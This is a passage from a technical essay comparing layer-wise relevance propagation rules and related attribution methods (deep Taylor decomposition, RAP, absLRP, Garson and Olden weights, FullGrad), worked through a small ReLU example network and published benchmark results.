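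An active ReLU unit always has a positive term, counting its bias, but the final linear layer may not. At (1, 3), the output is −3 and the only non-zero term is the −3 from the second hidden unit. The z⁺-rule assigns relevance only to positive terms, so it cannot distribute this −3. With α = 2 and β = 1, the αβ-rule multiplies −3 by −1 and assigns +3 to the hidden unit, so the attributions sum to 3 instead of −3. Class scores are often negative, which is one reason to use a signed rule in the last layer. The z⁺- and αβ-rules are also not additive across outputs, and they differ from rules that use the absolute size of each contribution.

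### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues had chosen their rules largely by judgement. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, tried to derive them. They started from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and gradient at a nearby point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

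If f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum divide f(x) among the inputs. Such an x̃ is called a root point and plays much the same role as DeepLIFT's reference. An earlier version of the paper, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), gives the example of a photograph of a building. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred, because the two would differ only in the building.

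Finding a root for a whole deep network takes a lot of computation, and the nearest root often looks identical to the original image. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one unit at a time and pass the results down, as in LRP.

For a single active ReLU unit, the expansion is exact. Start at the actual inputs and move in some direction v until the pre-activation reaches zero. The relevance of input i is then

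Rᵢ = wᵢvᵢ / (Σₖ wₖvₖ) × R

The direction determines the rule. The running network's first hidden unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, which is 3 at (2, 1). Four directions lead to four roots and four ways to divide the 3:

| How the inputs move | Root | x₁ | x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both towards zero | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | LRP-0 |
| Both towards zero, x₁ proportionally twice as fast | (2/7, 4/7) | 24/7 | −3/7 | γ = 1 |
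| Only x₁ | (1/2, 1) | 3 | 0 | z⁺ |
| By the shortest route | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 | w² |

The w²-rule in the last row divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. It gives x₂ a positive share because the shortest route to zero raises x₂.

The z⁺-rule comes from reducing only the inputs that increase the unit's activation. The other inputs don't change, so they get no relevance. Montavon and colleagues prefer this rule for hidden layers because the inputs there come from ReLUs and can't be negative, and the z⁺ root can't be negative either if the bias is zero or negative. They suggest z⁺ for every layer except the first, where the inputs may have either sign and other rules such as w² are available.

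The derivation also requires a heatmap with no negative attributions. This requirement rests on the stated assumption that the model contains no contradictory evidence. The derivation therefore leaves out negative contributions by assumption and doesn't show that they are unimportant. The assumption is false in the running network, where the second hidden unit works against the first.

Going from one unit to a deep network takes another assumption, because a hidden unit's relevance depends on the layers above it as well as on its own value. Montavon and colleagues treat the relevance as the unit's value times a positive constant, which then cancels out of the formula. But the ratio of relevance to value can change with the input. Under z⁺, the running network's first hidden unit has a relevance of 1 and a value of 3 at (2, 1), a ratio of 1/3. At (3, 1) its relevance is 2 and its value is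 5, a ratio of 2/5, although neither ReLU has switched.

### The objection that any map would do

The table of roots suggests the theory's main weakness: it allows many roots and gives little reason to choose among them. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) shows how serious this is in a network with several layers.

The central results on deep Taylor decomposition depend on whether a root moves when the input changes slightly. Suppose a hidden unit has the value h and the root h̃, and the gradient of the output with respect to h is c. Its relevance is then c(h − h̃). To pass relevance to the next layer down, deep Taylor decomposition takes the derivative of this expression with respect to the inputs. If h̃ stays fixed, it drops out, leaving c times the derivative of h, as in the ordinary chain rule. Repeating this step down to the inputs gives the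 gradient times the difference between the input and its root. If the root is zero, this is gradient × input, the method the theory was meant to improve on.

If the root h̃ moves with h, the derivative gains the factor 1 − dh̃/dh. A root that moves half as fast as h halves the relevance passed down, and one that moves equally fast in the opposite direction doubles it. The theory limits where the root can be but not how fast it can move. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

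They also proved that working layer by layer doesn't widen the choice of valid roots. For the expansion to be exact, the root must lie in the same linear region as the input, which is the set of points around it where the network has the same gradient. In deep networks these regions can be tiny. Montavon and colleagues had turned to single units partly because the roots of a whole network were too close to the input to be informative. This result removes much of the reason for working with single units.

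In practice, the rules are applied without checking whether their roots are valid. Sixt and Landgraf built a network with three layers, ten inputs and random weights, and calculated the roots for 1,000 random inputs. Every rule they tried produced some roots where the network's gradient differed from its gradient at the input. Some roots gave the same output as the input, so they couldn't explain that output. The network was untrained, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules don't guarantee valid roots.

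Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would remove the boundaries between regions. But a network with n layers would then involve derivatives of order n, whose behaviour is unclear. Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair the theory. They also note that the theory, unlike the Shapley value, has no set of conditions that only one method satisfies.

I find the objection convincing as a criticism of the derivation, but it doesn't show that z⁺ produces bad maps, since a rule can work well without a good theory behind it. Still, people who use z⁺ can't cite deep Taylor decomposition as evidence that its maps are right. Another problem with z⁺ is that its maps depend very little on a network's later layers.

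### A derivation from game theory

Montavon and colleagues did not derive the general αβ-rule. *Playing the Network Backward* derives it by describing the backward pass as a game in which two players move from the output towards the inputs. At each unit, the player whose turn it is chooses which input to visit next, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent.

The payoffs are logarithms of contributions, and the players also get a bonus for spreading their choices, so the best strategy is to choose each input with a probability proportional to its contribution. In the running example, the second hidden unit has positive terms of 2 and 1, so a player there goes to x₁ two thirds of the time and to x₂ one third of the time, which matches the z⁺ shares. An input's αβ attribution equals the output multiplied by the difference between the two players' weighted visits to that input, where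 α and β weight the positive and negative branches.

The game covers the whole αβ family on ReLU networks and doesn't use root points, so Sixt and Landgraf's argument doesn't apply to it. But a similar freedom remains, because the user still chooses α and β, and the paper acknowledges that a network doesn't determine which game to play. A smaller bonus for spreading makes the players concentrate on the largest contributions. At half the normal bonus, the probabilities at the second hidden unit would be 4/5 and 1/5. The game describes the αβ-rule exactly, but it doesn't establish whether we should use that rule.

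### Bounds and removal tests

No theory settles the choice, so the evidence has to come from how the rules behave. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, calculated how large attributions can become. They write α as 1 + β and start with a relevance of 1 at the output. If β = 0, every attribution lies between 0 and 1, however deep the network and however large its weights. The corresponding bound for the gradient is a product of the sizes of all the layers' weights.

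For α = 2 and β = 1, their bound on the range of attributions is 3 × 4ⁿ⁻¹ for a network with n layers. A tighter bound of 3ⁿ follows from the rule, since a unit passes on at most 2 + 1 = 3 times its relevance, ignoring signs. For 50 layers, even that is about 7 × 10²³, so the guarantee is of little practical use for α = 2, though it is useful for z⁺.

Binder and colleagues wanted these bounds because researchers often average heatmaps over many altered copies of an image. To test how quickly such averages converge, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three image classifiers (ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer SwinV2-Tiny). For each photograph, they made two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 copies by adding noise or changing the colours, then measured the distance between the two average heatmaps.

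The distances for squared gradients were tens to tens of thousands of times larger than those for the β-rule, mostly because of a difference in scale. With the average maps rescaled to the same length, the gradient distances were about 2 to 5 times those for β = 0, and 0.9 to 2.2 times those for β = 1. So z⁺ (β = 0) averages settle faster than gradient averages, by a modest factor. This is convenient, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, since a method that gave every image the same map would settle immediately.

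The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* tests faithfulness more directly. Using the same three classifiers, Binder and colleagues removed parts of 1,000 ImageNet images, starting with the most relevant, and tracked the fall in the class score. The maps became less faithful when β was too high or γ too low. For a picture of a tricycle, they describe γ = 10 as too low for SwinV2-Tiny and γ = 1,000 as appropriate.

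Those values of γ are surprisingly large, possibly because the paper's formulas leave the bias out of the denominator. For example, an active unit might have the terms 1 and −3 and a bias of 4. Without the bias, γ = 1 gives a denominator of 2 − 3 = −1, so the positive term gets a share of −2 and the negative term gets 3. At γ = 2 the denominator is zero. At γ = 10 the shares are 1.375 and −0.375, and at γ = 1,000 they are about 1.003 and −0.003. With the bias included, the denominator is positive for every γ. A value of γ from one paper may therefore be a poor choice in software that handles biases differently.

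*Playing the Network Backward* compared the rules on 565 photographs with outlines of the objects, using the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

| Method | Relevance on the object (higher is better) | Score after removing pixels (lower is better) | Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| γ = 2 | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |

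The αβ maps were the most stable, but the γ maps did better on the other two measures. The comparison slightly favours the γ-rule, because its settings were the best of several tried on other images. A modified αβ-rule that concentrates on the largest contributions put 0.711 of the relevance on the object, more than any other method, but its removal score worsened to 7.48. On the convolutional networks, the ε-rule did best at pixel removal on VGG-16 and the γ-rule did best on ResNet-50.

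### Graphs with a known signal

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) made small artificial graphs in which they knew which nodes determined the class. With photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels a network should use. The signal in each graph was in a central node and its neighbours (a hub), a connected group (a pathway), a chain of increasing strength (a cascade) or a single node (a needle). They applied four LRP rules to the same trained networks. The table shows the fraction of relevance, ignoring signs, that fell on the correct nodes.

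| Signal | ε | γ | αβ | z⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Pathway | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Cascade | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Needle | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

For the first three signals, the ε- and γ-rules always gave the highest score to a correct node, while the αβ- and z⁺-rules did so in only 60 to 64% of graphs. All four rules did badly on the needle, but the network was only 80% accurate there, so it may not have learned to use the right node.

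The test put z⁺ at a disadvantage. In half of the graphs, the signal consisted of strongly negative values. Higgins and colleagues' version of z⁺ sets negative inputs to zero, so it discarded this signal before assigning relevance. Montavon and colleagues had recommended z⁺ only for layers whose inputs can't be negative. The result is a good reason not to use z⁺ on signed data such as standardised gene measurements, but it is little evidence of how z⁺ performs in the hidden layers of an image classifier.

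### Different rules at different depths

Practitioners usually combine the rules as Samek and colleagues do, using signed rules near the output and rules that favour positive contributions in lower layers. Near the output, negative contributions often distinguish one class from another. For example, wheels may count for both a bicycle and a tricycle, while a third wheel counts against the bicycle. A positive-only rule would discard that difference. The top of the network also has few layers, so opposing relevances have little chance to build up there.

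A smoother rule than LRP-0 helps more in the lower convolutional layers than in the upper layers. The lower layers are numerous, and their units respond to simple local patterns that many classes share. LRP-0 would pass relevance through a long series of steps in which positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The first layer often needs its own rule because pixel values may be negative after scaling.

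Suppose we combine rules in the running network, using LRP-0 at the output and z⁺ in the hidden layer. The hidden units receive 3 and −2, as before. The first unit sends its 3 to x₁, and the second sends −4/3 to x₁ and −2/3 to x₂. The attributions are therefore 5/3 for x₁ and −2/3 for x₂, with nothing for the bias. They now include the second unit's negative contribution, which z⁺ alone had removed, but still leave out how x₂ lowers the first unit's activation. They are closer to the Shapley values of 2 and −1 than any row in this section's first table, though one small network is no reason to expect that in general.

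Sixt and Landgraf describe a widely used combination of rules from Kohlbrenner and colleagues, which applies LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and z⁺ in the convolutional ones. Unlike z⁺ alone, it produces maps that change with the class being explained. But Sixt and Landgraf argue that this works partly because convolutional layers mix little information between distant parts of an image. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid, the signed rule above it can raise or lower the relevance of each part of the grid, while z⁺ largely fixes the detail within each part. The sharp edges in such a map may therefore depend less on the class than the broad regions do.

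Montavon and colleagues, whom Sixt and Landgraf quote, later advised looking at the properties of each layer and asking users which explanations they find easiest to understand. This is reasonable for designing a display but risky for choosing a rule, because a map can be easy to understand and still be wrong about the network. Removal tests on that network are a better basis for choosing a rule.

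## What changes when contributions are weighed by absolute size?

An attribution can show how much an input mattered and which way it pushed the output. Taking absolute values keeps only the size. How much information about direction this removes depends on whether the absolute values are taken at the end, when each unit divides its relevance, or only in the denominator that scales the shares. The loss matters when the question is about direction. For example, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses signed LRP maps to show whether a variable pushes a prediction higher or lower.

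### Where the absolute value goes

The simplest choice is to finish the signed calculation and then take absolute values. In the running network at (2, 1), LRP-0 attributes 2 to x₁, −2 to x₂ and 1 to the bias, so their sizes are 2, 2 and 1. These sizes are enough to rank inputs by importance, and the signed values are still available. But taking absolute values at the end can't recover contributions that cancelled during propagation. The order also matters when pixels are grouped. Two neighbouring pixels with attributions of 5 and −5 have a combined importance of 0 if we add them first, and 10 if we take absolute values first.

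The proportional absolute-value rule ignores signs at every unit instead:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = |zᵢⱼ| / (Σₖ |zₖⱼ|) × Rⱼ

At the output, the terms 3 and −2 have absolute values that sum to 5, so the hidden units receive 0.6 and 0.4. The first hidden unit's terms are 4 and −1, and it sends 0.48 to x₁ and 0.12 to x₂. The second unit's terms are 2, 1 and −1, and it sends 0.20 to x₁, 0.10 to x₂ and 0.10 to the bias. The totals are 0.68 for x₁, 0.22 for x₂ and 0.10 for the bias.

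These add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. But x₂ now appears to support the output, as it did in Bach and colleagues' linear example in the first section. Every input's attribution has the same sign as the output, whether the input raised or lowered it. For example, at (1, 3), where the output is −3, the attributions are −0.6, −1.8 and −0.6.

A third option keeps the signs of the terms and uses their absolute values only to normalise, dividing zᵢⱼ by Σₖ |zₖⱼ|. The table compares the results at (2, 1).

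| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute values of LRP-0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Shares in proportion to size | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Signed terms divided by total size | 0.28 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The last two rows use the same path sizes. For x₁, the path through the first hidden unit has a size of 0.48 and raises the output, while the path through the second has a size of 0.20 and lowers it. The proportional rule adds these sizes to get 0.68, and the signed version subtracts the second from the first to get 0.28. Both of x₂'s paths lower the output, so only the sign of its attribution differs between the rows. The proportional rule measures how much of the calculation passes through an input, while the signed version measures the input's net effect on the output. When the signs are kept, the attributions no longer sum to the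 output.

Neither version can produce the very large shares that LRP-0 gives when terms nearly cancel. For the terms 10 and −9.9, the sizes of the shares are about 0.503 and 0.497, compared with 100 and 99 under LRP-0.

### Relative attributing propagation

Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) argue in *Relative Attributing Propagation* that cancellation hides important units. Suppose a unit does more than any other to activate two units in the layer above, one with large positive relevance and one with large negative relevance. The two messages it receives nearly cancel, so it gets almost no relevance. For a photograph of a dog, they found that the positive and negative parts of an LRP map highlighted the same places. Combining the parts left a speckle of positive and negative pixels, each taking the sign of whichever part was slightly larger there.

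RAP starts with the proportional absolute-value rule at the output. In each layer below, it divides all of a unit's relevance, R, among the unit's positive terms. It also divides an extra amount among the negative terms, equal to R times their fraction of the total absolute size. The unit therefore passes down more relevance than it received. RAP adds up this excess across the layer and subtracts it in equal parts from all the active units, which restores conservation and makes the relevance of the least influential units negative.

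In the running network, the hidden units again start with 0.6 and 0.4. RAP has a separate rule for pixels, but if we apply its hidden-layer step to the inputs and leave out the bias, x₁ receives 0.87 and x₂ receives 0.25. Their total is 0.12 too high, so we subtract 0.06 from each, leaving 0.81 and 0.19.

A negative number in a RAP map therefore means "less influential than most", but it is easy to misread as evidence against the class. A patch of sky that hardly affects the network's output gets a negative attribution, and a pixel that counts strongly against the class can get a positive one.

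RAP's maps are good at outlining objects. Nam and colleagues turned maps from the VGG-16 image classifier into masks for 4,276 ImageNet photographs and compared them with hand-drawn outlines. They scored each mask by dividing the area it shared with the object by the total area the two covered. RAP averaged 62.2%, compared with 55.8% for the z⁺-rule and 50.9% for the αβ-rule with α = 2. DeepSaliency, a system trained to find objects, scored 62.1%.

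They also erased up to 4,000 pixels per image, starting with the most negative. Accuracy hardly changed with RAP but fell quickly with the signed methods. This confirms that RAP's negative pixels are mostly irrelevant. It's weaker evidence against the signed methods, because the network had classified all the test images correctly, so accuracy could only fall. Erasing real evidence against a class should raise that class's score, which the test couldn't record.

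If a pixel raises the score by 5 along one path and lowers it by 5 along another, the contributions cancel to zero. This is a fault if the map is meant to show whether the network used the pixel, but not if it is meant to show the pixel's net effect on the score.

### absLRP

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, share the worry about cancellation but see two faults in RAP. Nothing justifies subtracting the excess equally from every active unit, and the z⁺-style shares inside RAP ignore how strong a unit's terms are. Their own rule, absLRP, passes relevance only to positive terms and divides by the absolute value of the unit's pre-activation:

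Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ⁺ / (|zⱼ| + ε) × Rⱼ

Two toy networks illustrate the difference between the z⁺-rule and absLRP. Both have two inputs equal to 1 and two hidden units that each output 1, which the network adds to get 2. In the first network, the hidden units compute 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁. In the second, the second unit computes 6x₂ − 5x₁ instead. The z⁺-rule gives each input half the relevance in both networks, because each hidden unit has only one positive term. absLRP also gives each input 0.5 in the first network, but in the second it gives x₁ 0.25 and x₂ 0.75 after rescaling, because the 6 counts three times as much as the 2.

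Vukadin and colleagues consider this more reasonable, and x₂ does deserve more credit than x₁. But absLRP still gives x₁ positive credit, even though setting x₁ to zero would raise the second network's output from 2 to 6. Around (1, 1), that network computes −3x₁ + 5x₂, so LRP-0 gives −3 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. The Shapley values with a zero reference are −1 and 3. The proportional absolute-value rule does worse than absLRP here because it gives x₁ more credit than x₂ (0.56 versus 0.44).

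Dividing by |zⱼ| also breaks conservation. In the running network, the first hidden unit receives 3/1 = 3 and passes 4/3 of that to x₁. The final attributions are 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which sum to 4 although the output is 1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 1 and 0, the same as the z⁺-rule.

Scaling all relevance scores by a common factor makes no difference to heatmaps and rankings, as *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) points out for the starting relevance. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) also conserves relevance only up to a factor, to avoid dividing by small values. But in absLRP the factor differs from unit to unit, so rescaling the finished map can't undo it. If a unit's inputs contribute 10 and −9.9, the positive input receives 100 times the unit's relevance, without a share of −99 times to offset it. Units whose inputs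 almost cancel can therefore dominate the map, a problem the z⁺-rule avoids.

The published pseudocode differs slightly from the formula. It computes |zᵢⱼ| + zᵢⱼ, which is twice the positive part. This changes only the scale in a simple chain of layers, but in a network with skip connections it would give extra weight to paths that pass through more layers.

absLRP also has an unusual starting point. It sets the relevance of the class being explained to 1 and that of every other class to −1/N, where N is the number of classes. The final map is then the chosen class's map minus a fraction of each of the others, so pixels that support every class tend to drop out. A negative pixel in this map supports other classes more than the chosen one. Because the rule divides by the size of each class's score, a class with a score close to zero can count for much more than −1/N suggests.

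To test the method, Vukadin and colleagues devised a measure called Global Attribution Evaluation (GAE), the product of two scores. For local consistency, they mask parts of an image and check whether the map changes in step with the output, and whether it highlights the areas where input times gradient is large. For contrastiveness, they join four photographs into a mosaic and check whether the map for one photograph's class stays within that photograph. These are the ImageNet results:

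| Network | absLRP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.272 | 0.207 (GuidedGradCAM) |
| ResNet50 | 0.272 | 0.283 (contrastive LRP) |
| ViT-Base | 0.075 | 0.047 (HiResCAM) |

The difference on ResNet50 was not statistically significant. Results on a second set of photographs, PascalVOC, followed the same pattern.

Much of absLRP's lead over older LRP rules probably comes from its starting point, which subtracts other classes. On VGG16, the z⁺-rule's local consistency was 0.318, not far below absLRP's 0.396, but its contrastiveness was only 0.003, compared with absLRP's 0.676, and its overall score was only 0.001. Contrastive LRP, which also subtracts other classes, scored 0.12 overall. Comparing the rules from the same starting point would make it clearer what the new denominator adds.

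GAE uses only the positive part of each map, so it can't show whether a method gets the direction of an input's effect right. absLRP also does less well on established measures than on GAE. In a removal test on VGG16, where lower is better, it scored 0.184, statistically tied with GuidedGradCAM's 0.177 and the z⁺-rule's 0.199. On ViT-Base it scored 0.457, seventh of eight methods, while the best scored 0.317.

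RAP's GAE score was 0.097 on VGG16 but 0.001 on ResNet50, although Nam and colleagues had found that it placed relevance on objects better than any competing method on a ResNet-50. The two groups used different measures and different code, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

### Garson's weights and Olden's

Ecologists argued about the same choice long before these image experiments. Garson published a method based on absolute weights in 1991, and Olden and Jackson published a signed alternative in 2002, according to the references in R Documentation's *olden*. Both methods describe a trained network as a whole, using its weights rather than any particular input.

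For a network with one hidden layer, let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ the weight from that unit to the output. Garson's importance, in the form used by *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, is

Σⱼ (|wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|) × |vⱼ|

which one then converts to a percentage. This is the proportional absolute-value rule with weights in place of contributions. Olden's method, also known as the connection weight approach, adds up the signed products:

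Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

In the running example, Garson's method gives 58% to x₁ and 42% to x₂. Olden's method gives 1 to x₁ and −2 to x₂, so it ranks x₂ first and shows that x₂ lowers the output. Olden's values equal the gradients at (2, 1). At (1, 3), where the first hidden unit is off, both gradients are −1, but Olden's values stay the same.

In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) compared such methods on simulated data, where they knew the true importance of each variable. An earlier comparison had used a real dataset and so had no correct answer to check against. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the variables correctly, with an average similarity of 0.92 between the true and estimated rankings. The other methods averaged between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's method came last, although it was the most widely used in ecology.

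A likely reason is that Garson's method adds the absolute sizes of opposing paths, so it can rate an input highly even when the input's effects cancel. Another weakness is that its percentages can change in a ReLU network even when the network's output doesn't. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. Doing this to the running network's second hidden unit changes Garson's percentages from 58 and 42 to 65 and 35, while Olden's products stay the same.

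Connection weights and a modified version of Garson's method can rank inputs identically, as they did in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*. But they measure different things. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* treats connection weights as the counterpart of signed regression coefficients, and Garson's method as the counterpart of a score for overall importance. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation*, which extends Garson's method to two hidden layers, warns that the method doesn't show whether a variable's effect is positive or negative.

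### Choosing what to keep in a language model

Absolute values are more naturally used to decide which parts of a large network to examine more closely. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces some components of a language model with a trained substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, a graph shows how the active features affect one another and the model's next word. Each connection's weight in the graph is the source feature's activation times the weight between the two features. These connection weights keep their signs, and those entering a feature add up to its pre-activation, much like the terms zᵢⱼ.

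Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every connection and scale each node's incoming connections to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They weight influence on the possible next words by the model's probability for each word, rank the nodes, and keep those that account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand. The open-source version offers a similar threshold, which *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* uses to select nodes.

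With the bias treated as a node, this calculation gives the hidden units in the running network influences of 0.6 and 0.4, and gives x₁, x₂ and the bias influences of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. This is the same proportional absolute-value rule, but losing direction does little harm here because the graph should include features that strongly suppress the answer as well as those that promote it, and also features whose two effects cancel. Once the important nodes are known, the original signed connections show the direction of each one's effects.

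Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence scores by switching off each feature and recording the change in later features. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between influence and the size of the change was 0.72. They ignored the change's direction because influence has no sign. The result supports using influence to prune, though part of the agreement may come from the test's design. They note that when attention patterns are frozen, such experiments nearly always confirm direct connections, so the harder test is whether indirect effects match.

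### Signs and optimal transport

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) gives a general account of what signed and unsigned rules can show. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. Here the quantity is relevance, which every unit must conserve.

Many flows satisfy that condition. To select one, the user assigns a reference number ρᵢⱼ to each connection. The theorem picks the flow whose proportions at every unit match those of the reference, as measured by relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of proportions are identical. That flow is

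Rᵢ←ⱼ = ρᵢⱼ / (Σₖ ρₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

provided that no unit's reference numbers add up to zero. Using zᵢⱼ as the reference gives LRP-0, and using zᵢⱼ⁺ gives the z⁺-rule. Using |zᵢⱼ| gives the proportional absolute-value rule.

If the reference is never negative, every attribution is zero or has the same sign as the output, so no rule of this kind can show that an input opposed the output, whatever numbers the user chooses. A signed reference allows attributions of both signs.

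Relative entropy compares only sizes, so the theorem needs a separate condition for signs. For a unit with relevance 1 and terms 2 and −1, the signed shares are 2 and −1. The absolute-value rule gives 2/3 and 1/3, which have the same relative sizes and also add up to 1, so the relative entropy is the same for both pairs. Gibaru and Nyiri exclude the second pair by requiring the shares to match the signs of the reference.

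One advantage of unsigned rules is that their shares are probabilities. We can walk back from the output, choosing an input at each unit with probability equal to its share. Under the proportional absolute-value rule, 68% of such walks through the network in the running example end at x₁. Signed shares such as 3 and −2 can't be interpreted as probabilities.

The walks also show which hidden units connect a region of an image to the output. Gibaru and Nyiri applied the z⁺-rule to VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs. The animal's head typically covered 21% of the image but received 51% of the pixels' relevance. Half of the head's relevance passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer.

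The theorem doesn't establish which reference to use or whether the resulting map is faithful, as Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge. They tested this separately by blurring square patches of 200 photographs, once starting with the most relevant patch and once starting with the least relevant. They then measured the gap between the two score curves, where a larger gap is better.

| Rule on VGG-16 | Negative relevance in the map | Gap |
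|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 50% | 0.053 |
| αβ (α = 2), adjusted to conserve relevance | 20% | 0.431 |
| z⁺ | 0% | 0.431 |
| Random map | – | −0.001 |

Keeping some negative relevance did not hurt performance here, since the αβ-rule did as well as the z⁺-rule. LRP-0 did little better than chance, but the test summed the signed attributions within each patch, where LRP-0's positive and negative values largely cancelled. Ranking patches by the total absolute size of their attributions might give a different result.

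## When do the contributions add up, and what does that guarantee?

Contributions add up to the output, or to the change in output from a reference, if every step of the backward pass preserves the total it receives. Biases, stabilising constants, products of units and some common layers can all prevent this. A correct total does not guarantee that the individual contributions are correct, because an input with no effect on a network's output can still get two thirds of the credit.

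The table collects the results for the running network at (2, 1), where the output is 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Total | What the total equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | −2 | – | 0 | Neither |
| LRP-0 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Output |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | 1.79 | −1.75 | 0.87 | 0.91 | Neither |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.31 | −0.41 | 0.10 | 1 | Output |
| LRP-z⁺ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Output |
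| LRP-αβ, α = 2 | 8/3 | −8/3 | 1 | 1 | Output |
| Proportional absolute-value rule | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1 | Output |
| Signed terms ÷ total size | 0.28 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.16 | Neither |
| RAP | 0.81 | 0.19 | – | 1 | Output |
| absLRP, before rescaling | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Neither |
| DeepLIFT Rescale, reference (0, 0) | 8/3 | −5/3 | – | 1 | Change |
| DeepLIFT Rescale, reference (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | – | −1 | Change |
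| DeepLIFT RevealCancel, reference (0, 0) | 13/6 | −7/6 | – | 1 | Change |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | 8/3 | −5/3 | – | 1 | Change |
| Shapley value, reference (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | – | 1 | Change |

The contributions in one DeepLIFT row add up to −1 because the output at its reference, (1, 0), is 2. Among the rows that add up to 1, the contribution of x₂ ranges from −8/3 to 0.22.

The totals of 0.16 and 4 come from rules that divide by something other than the sum of the terms they distribute. The totals of 0 and 0.91 have other causes.

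### Biases

Gradient × input totals 0 because it leaves out the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that every ReLU network satisfies

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ

where the first sum runs over the inputs and the second over all the biases. The running network has one bias, −1, and raising it lowers the output at a rate of 1. Its term is (−1) × (−1) = 1, which is exactly what gradient × input was missing.

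The proof starts with a network that has no biases. As noted in the section on DeepLIFT, scaling the input of such a network by a positive number k doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, so f(kx) = k f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x). The result extends to networks with biases if we count each bias as an extra input, as in the section on LRP.

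The bias terms can account for the whole output. In the saturated example from the first section, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the outer bias gets 1, while x and the inner bias get 0. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 assigns the 1 to x instead. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer the attribution to the bias because it doesn't depend on a reference. That attribution correctly explains why the output is 1, but not why it rose from 0 to 1, which is usually what someone asking about x wants to know.

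In an image classifier, the bias terms can also appear on the heatmap. A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position in the image, so the bias's shares form a small picture. Srinivas and Fleuret take the absolute values of these pictures, rescale them and add them to the gradient × input map to produce a heatmap they call FullGrad. When they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked least important in ImageNet photographs, the output changed less with FullGrad than with four other methods, including integrated gradients. But because of the absolute values and rescaling, the heatmap no longer adds up to the exact total. Sarpong and Commey list FullGrad as complete, which is true of the equation above but not of the heatmap.

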